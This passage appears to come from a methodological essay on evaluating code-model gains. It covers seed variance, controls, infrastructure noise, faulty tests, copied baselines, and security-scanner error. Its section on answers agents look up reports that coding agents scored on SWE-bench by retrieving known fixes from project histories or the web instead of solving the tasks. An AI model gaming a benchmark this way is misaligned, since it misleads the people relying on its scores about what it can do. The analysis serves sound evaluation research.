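Wang objects that seed spread "does not correspond to the statistical standard". He compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds, running the usual significance test on each pair's task-level results. If the seed had no effect beyond chance in the answers and tasks, 5% of pairs should have had p < 0.05. More than 5% did on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and fewer than 5% did on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage.

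The figures from Madaan and colleagues show the same pattern. The table's third column is what Wang's rule of thumb predicts for two equally good models, and the fourth is the seed spread multiplied by √2, because both models vary with the seed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expected standard error of a difference | Standard deviation of the difference between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
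| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.47 points | 0.30 points |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.53 points | 0.85 points |

On Natural Questions, a significant difference between two models can easily be due to the seed, so the better model may not have come from a better method. On HumanEval and HellaSwag, a gain could be larger than the spread across seeds and still be too small to show an advantage on new tasks.

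Wang's objection is therefore right about claims beyond the benchmark, and Madaan and colleagues are right that only other seeds can show whether a method's gain will recur. A claim that a method makes models better at a certain kind of task has to hold both across seeds and beyond the benchmark. Plesner and colleagues are careful to state that their intervals across seeds concern a fixed set of 90 problems.

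### A control trained on neutral data

Even with many seeds, a comparison with the original model measures the combined effect of everything that changed during fine-tuning. The hypothetical team trained on secure code, but it also trained on more code, in a certain format and style. Any of these could have reduced the number of insecure outputs. To attribute the reduction to the security content, the team needs a control model trained from the same base model for the same number of steps on ordinary code of similar length, language and format.

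Suppose it trains three models on each kind of data.

| Hypothetical models | Insecure outputs in 100 tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned on neutral code | 33, 35, 37 | 35 |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 30, 32, 34 | 32 |

The secure-code models improved on the original model by 8 points (p = 0.02), but on the neutral models by only 3 (p = 0.14). Further training of any kind would explain five of the 8 points, and the evidence that training on secure code produced the other three is weak. A company choosing between the original model and a fine-tuned one can still rely on the 8 points, because the cause of the improvement doesn't affect that choice.

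Training can change a model's scores for reasons that have little to do with what the training is meant to teach. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained with different rewards had HumanEval scores ranging from 7.3% to 73.2% after one pass through the data. The paper attributes most of this spread to how quickly each model learned the required answer format. The code scores became similar later in training.

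An especially strict control in reinforcement learning is to train the model on the same problems but with random rewards. If the model still improves, the correctness of the rewards cannot explain all of the improvement it shows with correct rewards. A dispute over results in mathematics made the need for this control clear. Plesner and colleagues cite a finding by Shao and colleagues (2025) that Qwen models can learn from incorrect rewards, and a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang (2026), who maintain that noise in the rewards does hurt performance.

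Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this control for their Greek models. Correct rewards cut the share of answers that ignored the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards left it about the same. They also tried selecting training examples by the quality of the reasoning. This did no better than choosing the same number of examples at random, which they could not have learned by comparing the trained model only with the original.

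If the ordinary code used for the control contains many vulnerabilities, training on it may make the model less secure, which would make the secure data look more effective than it is. The team should therefore report the scores of all three groups.

### Prompts and steering vectors

Some changes to a code model involve no training, so they have no training seed. But they usually depend on some other choice that could have been different, and that choice plays the same role as the seed.

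To show that security prompts help in general, a study has to test more than one wording. *Broken by Default* (2026) added one set of security instructions to 50 coding prompts and tested five models with and without it. The average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, with changes for individual models ranging from a 12-point drop (calculated from the averages) to a 2-point rise. The five models give some idea of how the effect varies between models, but not between wordings. Repeating the test a hundred times would measure the effect of these instructions very precisely, but it still wouldn't show whether telling a model to write secure code generally helps.

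To test the general claim, a team could have several people write security instructions independently and treat each version as one observation. The calculation is the same as for seeds, so with three wordings and a standard deviation of 4 points, the average gain would have to exceed 9.9 points. The control, equivalent to neutral training data, is an instruction of similar length that does not mention security. A company that will deploy one exact prompt needs to test only that prompt.

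Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes it as finding a direction in the model's internal representations and intervening along it. A team might take pairs of secure and insecure programs, average the difference in the model's internal activity between the two programs in each pair, and add the resulting vector whenever the model writes code. Another set of pairs would give a somewhat different vector, so the choice of examples is a source of variation, as the seed is in training. The team should build several vectors from separate sets of examples and compare them with vectors of the same length built from pairs that differ in something unrelated to security.

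## Which errors remain however often the evaluation is repeated?

If the hypothetical team runs its baseline on a machine with too little memory, some good programs will crash, and they will crash again when the team repeats the run. This is a *systematic error*, which pushes a score in the same direction every time. Chance error varies from one repetition to the next, so averaging reduces it. If a score has a systematic error of *b* points and single runs have a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *K* runs typically misses the true score by

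√(*b*² + *σ*²/*K*).

With *b* = 3 and *σ* = 1.5, the typical error is 3.4 points for one run and 3.0 for ten.

Repetition also leaves task-sampling error in place. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a revised analysis of the LeetCode runs described earlier, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate that unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. They note that their calculation leaves out grading errors. LeetCode's tests are incomplete, and a wrong program that passes them once will usually pass again.

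### When a systematic error cancels

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it contains the difference between their systematic errors:

measured gain = true gain + (*b*_new − *b*_old) + chance error.

The systematic error cancels only if it changes both scores by the same number of points. Suppose ten of the team's 164 functional tasks have a faulty test that no program can pass. If each model would otherwise solve six of the ten, both scores are 3.7 points too low and the gain is correct. But if the baseline would solve six and the fine-tuned model eight, the measured gain is 1.2 points too small, even though the tests were the same for both models.

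The error does not cancel at all when it affects only one side of the comparison. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found such a case in mathematics. Several papers had reported that new training methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions. The software used for the ordinary fine-tuning split each batch of examples into parts and, because of a bug, trained the model on only the first part. A smaller bug gave some examples the wrong weight. The new methods ran on different software that did not have the main bug.

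Fixing both bugs raised the baseline's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. Repetition had given no warning, since three training seeds with the faulty software had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. With the bugs fixed, ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0% on the mathematics tests, ahead of the best published result for a new method, 53.2%. (That 53.2% is itself a copied score, which Limozin and colleagues did not reproduce.)

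### Computing resources

An agent installs software and runs programs while it works, so its score depends on the machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and tried six resource settings. The strictest enforced the recommended amounts exactly, so an attempt ended if it exceeded the memory limit even briefly. The most generous had no limit.

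| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented spurious crashes. This hardly changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, so at least 2 points of the rise must have come from something other than prevented crashes. With the extra resources, agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

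The same resource limit can affect two models differently. In a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing standard data science packages and exceed a tight memory limit before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A tight limit favors economical programs, while a loose one favors agents that make good use of resources. Both are reasonable to test, but they can rank the same models differently.

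The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard differences below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. Moderate changes in resources moved Terminal-Bench scores by just under 2 points, and chance error adds to that. The 3-point threshold is a judgement based mostly on Anthropic's own models, so it may be too low or too high elsewhere.

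### Faulty tests

Software engineers screened SWE-bench Verified to keep only fair tasks, but some faulty ones remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, where faults are probably less common because o3 could solve them.

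In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails every time. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. For example, the tests for one task check fixes for three bugs in a mathematics function, though the description covers only one.

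These faults do not affect all models equally. A model that saw the original solution in training may have memorized the name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter that the description did not clearly request, and the model recalled it from a project's release notes. A fine-tuned model and its baseline share most of their training, so this problem should be smaller for the hypothetical team than for someone comparing models from different laboratories.

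OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks that often require larger changes. It withdrew that recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. AI agents, with a final human check, counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers who reviewed the benchmark separately counted 249. As before, some tests reject correct programs, but others check too little and let incomplete programs pass. The engineers judged insufficient checking to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review found the same in 4.1%.

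Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went further and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. Their count is higher partly because it includes 223 tasks whose only specific change was a small fix to the grading software. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The tests expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", and every agent failed. After the researchers clarified the instructions, all five systems they checked solved the task. They removed another task because its tests accepted a cache that never stored anything.

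### Answers that agents look up

SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are public. An agent with internet access can search for the fix, and one with the project's full history may find it there. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents retrieve fixes in these ways. The article comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer.

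An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions. Cursor then reran several models on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages. For these runs, it removed the project history and blocked internet access, except for downloads from approved package sites.

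| Benchmark and model | Open access | Closed access | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 points |

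On the Multilingual benchmark, the error nearly cancels between the two GPT models, whose difference changes from 1.2 points with open access to 0.8 with closed access. But the newer Opus model's lead over the older one falls from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent gain disappears. The error can also make a difference look smaller than it is. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's lead over Composer grows from 12.4 to 19.0 points when access is closed.

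Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points, far less than the 63% share of retrieved answers, so it apparently could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. The size of the fall also depends on the prompt, since telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer. Blocking the internet may also remove some legitimate help.

Cursor has a commercial interest in how models compare, although its own model had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro. Other evidence supports its findings. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks it solved, and only 237 of those remained solved after they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the code. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, whereas chance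 would produce roughly equal numbers. According to The Decoder, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied answers from project histories.

### Baselines copied from another paper

Many papers run only their own model and take the baseline's score from an earlier publication. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open language models. Of these, 22 copied at least some comparison scores, and 8 reran the other models under a single setup. Language models classified the reports and no person checked the classifications, so the counts are approximate.

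A score copied from an earlier paper depends on that paper's *harness*, the software that presents the tasks and runs the model, including any scaffold, prompt and settings. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored several published models in one harness. The new scores typically differed from the published ones by about 2 points, but Dream-7B, a small open model, scored 44.5% on HumanEval instead of 57.9%. The paper attributes the gap to differences in how the programs were generated or processed before testing. Using the published Dream-7B score as the baseline would have made a new model look about 13 points worse relative to Dream-7B than using the rescored one.

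Changing only the prompt can change a model's score substantially. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with 27 versions of the prompt, and the gap between a model's best and worst prompts ranged from 6 to 32 points. Each score came from one greedy answer per task, so some gap would appear by chance, but chance could hardly explain 32 points.

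Researchers disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters for agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified differ between scaffolds by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

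Controlled experiments usually find smaller scaffold effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from zero. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that changing the harness altered the results on about as many tasks as rerunning the agent did, a median of 13% on its harder set. Dan and colleagues tested three scaffolds and found that scores differed by at most 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by up to 7.5 for a weaker model, Inkling.

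The controlled figures are the better estimate of the scaffold's own effect, but they may understate the error in a copied baseline, because two published scores can also differ in memory limits, internet access and the set of tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of technical difficulties.

A baseline can be too low even when a team runs it itself. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning, mainly using mathematics results. In most of them, the model's score before training was well below its score in official or standardised evaluations, and some trained models scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. Likely causes included poor prompts and software that failed to recognise correct answers, so training may have taught the models little more than the expected answer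 format. Training may still have helped, because a better setup might also have raised the trained models' scores.

### A narrow interval around the wrong gain

Suppose two agents are equally good, but a laboratory runs the new one with plenty of memory and the old one under a tight memory limit that lowers its score by 3 points. Each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, which was the median in the ten-run experiment on SWE-bench Verified. After *K* runs of each agent, the standard error of the measured gain is 1.5 × √(2/*K*).

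| Runs of each agent | Standard error | Typical 95% interval for the gain | Chance that the interval includes the true gain of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | −1.2 to 7.2 points | 71% |
| 4 | 1.1 points | 0.9 to 5.1 points | 19% |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 1.7 to 4.3 points | 0.6% |
| 25 | 0.4 points | 2.2 to 3.8 points | practically none |

With one run, the laboratory would probably conclude that it had no clear evidence of a gain. With 25 runs, it would report a highly significant improvement of 3 points, all of it due to the memory limit. The narrow interval correctly describes the difference between the two setups, but not the difference between the agents. Adding tasks or training seeds would also narrow the interval without removing this error.

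Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in simulations of evaluations that depend on a choice of prompt and of AI judge. The more items the evaluation had, the less often an ordinary 95% interval contained the true value. His remedy is to vary those choices and average over them, which turns part of the systematic error into chance error. If results vary with a standard deviation of *S* between prompts and *R* between runs, then *V* prompts with *K* runs each give

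standard error = √(*S*²/*V* + *R*²/(*VK*)).

If *S* and *R* are both 2 points, 25 runs with one prompt give a standard error of 2.0 points, while five runs with each of five prompts give a standard error of 1.0. Varying the prompt does not correct a faulty test, which rejects the same correct programs however the prompt is worded.

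## What does it take to show that code became safer without losing function?

The hypothetical team makes two claims when it writes "safer code at no cost in functionality". It has to show that insecure programs became rarer, which depends on a security check that may be wrong. It also has to show that the code kept its functionality, and a comparison that is too small can miss a loss.

### How a scanner can create a gain

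Security benchmarks are small. CodeGuard+, which combines unit tests with checks by the static analyser CodeQL, has 91 tasks by one count and 94 by another, and CWEval has 119. Each program therefore changes the score by about one percentage point, so errors on a handful of programs can produce a gain large enough to publish.

Suppose the baseline and the fine-tuned model both write insecure programs on 40 of 100 tasks. A scanner catches 80% of the baseline's insecure programs. The fine-tuned model writes code differently, for example by moving a dangerous call into a helper function, so the scanner catches only 60% of its insecure programs.

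| Hypothetical results on 100 tasks | Baseline | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs | 40 | 40 |
| Share the scanner detects | 80% | 60% |
| Reported as insecure | 32 | 24 |
| Insecure programs among those that passed the scan | 8 of 68 | 16 of 76 |

The reported rate falls by eight points although the code is no safer, and rescanning the same programs gives the same result. A reviewer who checks only the scanner's alarms will not notice, because the programs it missed are all among those that passed. The team also has to check passed programs from both models, preferably without knowing which model wrote them.

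Scanners also raise false alarms. If a share *v* of the programs is insecure, and the scanner flags a share *s* of the insecure programs and a share *f* of the secure ones, then

reported rate = *s* × *v* + *f* × (1 − *v*).

When *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the reported gain is the true gain multiplied by (*s* − *f*), so the scanner's errors shrink it. If the error rates differ between the models, they can create a false gain, or hide or reverse a real one.

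Manual inspection shows that the shrinkage can be severe. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) compared three static analysers and two language-model judges with their own inspection of programs from Mistral-7B, a small open model, after it was fine-tuned for security. Half of the 42 programs in their table were vulnerable (the text gives the sample size as 44). The last column is calculated from their counts.

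| Detector | Flagged, of 21 vulnerable programs | Flagged, of 21 secure programs | *s* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 20 | 18 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B as judge | 21 | 21 | 0 |

With these error rates, a true fall of eight points would appear as a fall of about one point at most. CodeQL missed nearly everything and Qwen flagged nearly everything, so they are equally uninformative about a gain. Because the sample is small, CodeQL's true detection rate on such programs could be anywhere from about 3% to 29%.

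Language models may also overlook the small edits that make code secure. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its fixed version. They studied vulnerability detection, not code generation, but evaluators use the same kinds of model to judge generated programs. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than they would have if the verdicts were independent. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text the two functions share determines the verdict. A fine-tuned model's program may likewise share most of its text with the baseline's, so a model judging both may miss a difference in security.

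They report a net score, the share of pairs judged correctly minus the share judged exactly backwards, which equals *s* − *f*. On their set of 1,000 pairs, it was 0.22 for Grok 4.3, 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.09 for GPT-5.2, and the 95% interval included zero for 37 of the 68 models. F1, a common summary of a detector's accuracy, hides this weakness, since a judge that flags everything would get 0.67. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and only weakly with how often it judged the pair correctly (0.16).

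Judges can do better with more evidence. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, ran each program on a specific attack and gave the judge, GPT-5 nano, the code, a trace of what the program did and the outcome that the attack must not achieve. The trace can matter more than the output. When an attacker requests a forbidden file, two programs may return the same empty result even though one of them opened the file first. The judge made 36 errors on 307 verdicts that people had checked, which gives an *s* − *f* of about 0.76. (Half of these verdicts concerned functional tests.)

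However, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of failing code from GPT models and about 20% from other models. If both kinds of model wrote insecure programs 40% of the time, these false accepts alone would lower the reported rates to 36% for GPT models and 32% for the others. When Patir and colleagues simulated the effect of judging errors on their ranking, the best model stayed first in at least 98.7% of simulations. But the simulations applied the same error rates to every model, so they do not test for this bias.

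### Four methods tested on the same programs

The main experiment by Dai and colleagues tested four published methods for making models write safer code:

- SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune the model on examples of secure and insecure code.
- CodeGuard+, a decoding method that shares its name with the benchmark, steers the choice of tokens towards secure code and adds security advice to the prompt.
- PromSec scans the generated program, repairs it with a second neural network and has the model derive a new prompt from the repaired version. It repeats this until the scanner finds nothing.

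Unlike most earlier evaluations, theirs scored security and functionality on the same programs, using 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,201 from SecCodePLT. The SecCodePLT tasks had no suitable functional tests, so they had a language model write test inputs and ran the reference solutions to get the expected outputs. They tested five small open models, chosen to match the original papers, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They could apply only PromSec to the two commercial models, because the other methods need access to a model's weights or decoding.

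Results on how secure the code was, and on whether a method made it safer, depended on the scanner. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, CodeQL rated 98.8% of programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. CodeQL also rated nearly 100% of the unmodified models' programs secure, which left almost no room for improvement. On SecCodePLT, PromSec made the code of DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral safer according to Bandit but less safe according to Bearer. For their combined results, Dai and colleagues counted a program as secure only if none of the three scanners flagged it.

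The table shows PromSec's results on BigCodeBench. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| Share of programs | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with PromSec | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Pass all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| Pass all tests and no scanner flags them | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |
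| Secure share of the working programs | 63% | 77% | 62% | 77% |

PromSec raised GPT-3.5's security scores by about nine points on two scanners, Bandit and Bearer, but the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell by 7.7 points. Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for a comparison of this size, so random variation in the tasks and answers cannot explain the fall. GPT-4o's fall of 2.1 points is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. PromSec uses a scanner such as Bandit while generating code, so a gain on Bandit alone would have been poor evidence of safer code, but GPT-3.5's score on Bearer rose by almost as much.

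Most other combinations of method and model also produced fewer secure working programs than the unmodified models. CodeGuard+ was a partial exception. On BigCodeBench, it did better than the unmodified CodeLlama and Mistral but worse than the unmodified DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. It had an advantage in this test because Dai and colleagues chose its constraints based on the vulnerabilities scanners had found in the unmodified model's code.

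Tracking individual tasks shows which programs lost functionality. According to counts reconstructed from the published percentages, GPT-3.5 originally wrote 212 working programs with a detected vulnerability and 367 without one. With PromSec, 43 of the 212 became secure but stopped working. Another 115 of the 367 also stopped working, although the scanners had found no vulnerabilities in them. Run-to-run variation could account for some of these losses.

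Manual inspection suggests that it is not the main cause. Dai and colleagues examined the tasks on which DeepSeek-Coder's program had gone from working but insecure to "secure" but non-working. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Programs | Vulnerable code removed | Junk or irrelevant code | Vulnerability missed by the scanners | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
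| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In 143 of the 183 programs, the vulnerable lines had disappeared along with the functionality they provided. One task asked for code that creates files containing random numbers. DeepSeek-Coder's original program worked, but an attacker could make it write outside the intended folder. With CodeGuard+, the model produced only the import lines and the function's header, which pass any security check. These figures cover one model on one benchmark, and only programs that had lost their functionality.

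The methods also introduced some vulnerabilities. When asked to copy a spreadsheet, the unmodified Qwen2.5-Coder used a data-processing library. With CodeGuard+, it inserted the file names into a system command, so an attacker could run commands through a malicious file name.

The models in this study are now old. Dai and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the design of the methods and should affect other models too, but they did not test stronger ones. The evidence from SecCodePLT is also weaker than the benchmark's size suggests. GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of its tasks, and with PromSec the share of programs that were both secure and working fell from 4.0% to 3.5%, a difference of about six programs.

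### Scores that point in different directions

A program can work or not, and it can be secure or not. Researchers combine these four outcomes in different ways:

- The *secure rate* is the share of all programs that are secure.
- *Security among working programs* is the share of working programs that are secure.
- The *joint score* is the share of all programs that both work and are secure.

In the hypothetical example, insecure outputs fell from 40 to 32 on 100 tasks. Suppose the team adds functional tests to these tasks and gets the following results.

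| Hypothetical results on 100 security tasks | Baseline | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Works, secure | 30 | 24 |
| Works, insecure | 30 | 16 |
| Does not work, secure | 30 | 44 |
| Does not work, insecure | 10 | 16 |
| **Secure rate** | 60% | 68% |
| **Security among working programs** | 50% | 60% |
| **Joint score** | 30% | 24% |

The team's eight-point gain is therefore compatible with a model that writes fewer secure working programs. The secure rate rises because the fine-tuned model writes more programs that don't work, and about three quarters of the non-working programs from either model are secure. The share of working programs that are secure also rises, because the number of working programs falls from 60 to 40 and most of the lost ones were insecure.

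Measuring security only among working programs also means comparing the models on different tasks. The 40 tasks that the fine-tuned model still solves may be easier and offer fewer chances to write a vulnerability. The PromSec results on BigCodeBench follow the same pattern, with security among working programs rising from 63% to 77% for GPT-3.5 while the joint score fell.

The joint score also omits the drop in working but insecure programs, from 30 to 16. These are the insecure programs most likely to reach users. Suppose a company values a secure working program at 1, a program that doesn't work at 0, and an insecure working program at −*c*. The baseline is then worth 30 − 30*c* and the fine-tuned model 24 − 16*c*, so the fine-tuned model is better when *c* is above 6/14, or about 0.43. A company that fears vulnerabilities could reasonably prefer it. Publishing all four counts lets each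 reader make this calculation.

Santos de Moura and colleagues focus on the share of programs that work but are insecure, which they call the functionality-security gap. This gap can narrow because a model breaks programs, as in the hypothetical example. It can also stay wide while a model improves. Over three generations of Google's largest models, the share of working programs rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were both working and secure rose by about as much, so the gap hardly changed.

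Measures with similar names can be calculated differently. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) generates five programs per task and calculates, for each task, the share of working programs that are secure. It then averages these shares over all tasks, counting a task with no working programs as zero. A task scores 100% if all five programs work and are secure. If a changed model then writes one secure working program and four that fail, the task still scores 100%, although its joint score has fallen to 20%. With only one program per task, this measure equals the joint score.

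Partial credit for functionality can change the result again. Dai and colleagues propose a score called SAFE, which gives an insecure program zero and a secure program that passes a share *t* of its functional tests

(*e*^*t* − 1) / (*e* − 1).

Under SAFE, a secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.38. On SecCodePLT, PromSec raised GPT-4o's SAFE score from 10.7% to 12.3% but lowered its joint score from 4.0% to 3.5%. Dai and colleagues reasonably argue that a nearly correct program is still useful to a developer who can finish it. But a team that chooses between these scores after seeing the results can report either a gain or a loss.

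The joint score cannot be calculated from the other two totals. If a share *F* of programs work and a share *S* are secure on the same tasks, the joint score can be anything from *F* + *S* − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of *F* and *S*. For the fine-tuned model in the table, *F* = 40% and *S* = 68%, so the joint score could be anything from 8% to 40%. These limits do not apply when the two shares come from different benchmarks.

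### How uncertain joint scores are

*DUALGAUGE* tested ten models on 307 tasks, with one program per task at temperature 0. In Python, the best directly prompted model, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, wrote programs that were both correct and secure for only 14.8% of tasks, with a 95% interval from 10.6% to 19.3%. Patir and colleagues calculated the interval with a bootstrap over tasks, so it includes task-sampling error. The weakest model, Codestral, scored 3.7%, with an interval from 1.6% to 6.1%, although the paper's main table gives it 4.5%. Models in the middle of the ranking had overlapping intervals, and the paper describes their order as approximate.

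Patir and colleagues also use a sign test to show that the gap between functional and joint success is not due to chance. For each model, they compare the number of tasks passed functionally but not jointly with the number passed jointly but not functionally. The second number is always zero, because joint success requires passing the functional tests. The test is therefore significant whenever at least six working programs fail the security tests, and it adds no information to the two scores.

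Santos de Moura and colleagues generated 100 programs per task, so very little run-to-run variation remains in their averages. They calculated the gap for each of the 119 tasks and compared model generations using a regression that treats results on the same task as related. For Google's largest models, the gap narrowed by 2.7 points between the first and third generations (p = 0.49). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.9 points and a 95% interval from roughly 10 points narrower to 5 points wider. The interval is this wide despite 11,900 programs per model, because those programs cover only 119 tasks.

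An overall improvement can also hide new weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote almost no code with integer overflows, in which a number exceeds the range the program can store, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also did worse than earlier ones on a weakness that lets an attacker exhaust a computer's resources. They used search patterns that an attacker can make extremely slow, where the earlier models had used plain text searches. The benchmark averages fewer than four tasks for each of its 31 types of weakness, so a finding about one type may not carry over to other tasks.

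*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured vulnerabilities in cryptographic code, using five programs for each of 150 prompts under each of three kinds of security guidance. Its bootstrap resamples the 750 programs under each kind of guidance individually, which is pseudo-replication because results for the same prompt may be correlated. At a vulnerability rate of 70%, this gives an interval of about ±3 percentage points. If the five programs for a prompt always had the same result, the correct interval would be about ±7 points. For a claim about new prompts, the right width is between these two.

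SEEK retrieves examples of past vulnerabilities and their fixes and adds them to the prompt. On the 94 scenarios of the CodeGuard+ benchmark, it raised the joint score of Gemma 4 31B from 64.7% to 77.5%. Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 4.7 points for such a comparison with one program per task, and averaging five programs per task should reduce it. The 12.8-point gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the tasks and answers.

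The evidence for SEEK's central idea, arranging its examples in a graph of related weaknesses, is weaker. Replacing the graph with an ordinary search reduced the score to 73.4%, a drop of 4 points, which is less than one standard error by the same rule. This benchmark checks security with CodeQL, and retrieved fixes change how a model writes code, so part of either gain could also come from a change in what CodeQL detects.

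Cichoń and Dmitruk reduced sampling noise by running each detector on every function three times and taking the majority verdict. Their 95% intervals were still about ±5 points with 200 pairs and ±2.5 points with 1,000. When they ranked seven models on each of six benchmarks, a paired bootstrap could separate only 3 of the 36 pairs of adjacently ranked models.

### A loss that is not significant

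On the functional benchmark, the hypothetical team's model went from 82 passes to 80 out of 164, a change of −1.2 points. If it newly solved 8 tasks and no longer solved 10, the paired standard error is 2.6 points and the 95% interval runs from −6.3 to +3.8 points. A sign test on the 18 tasks whose outcome changed gives p = 0.81.

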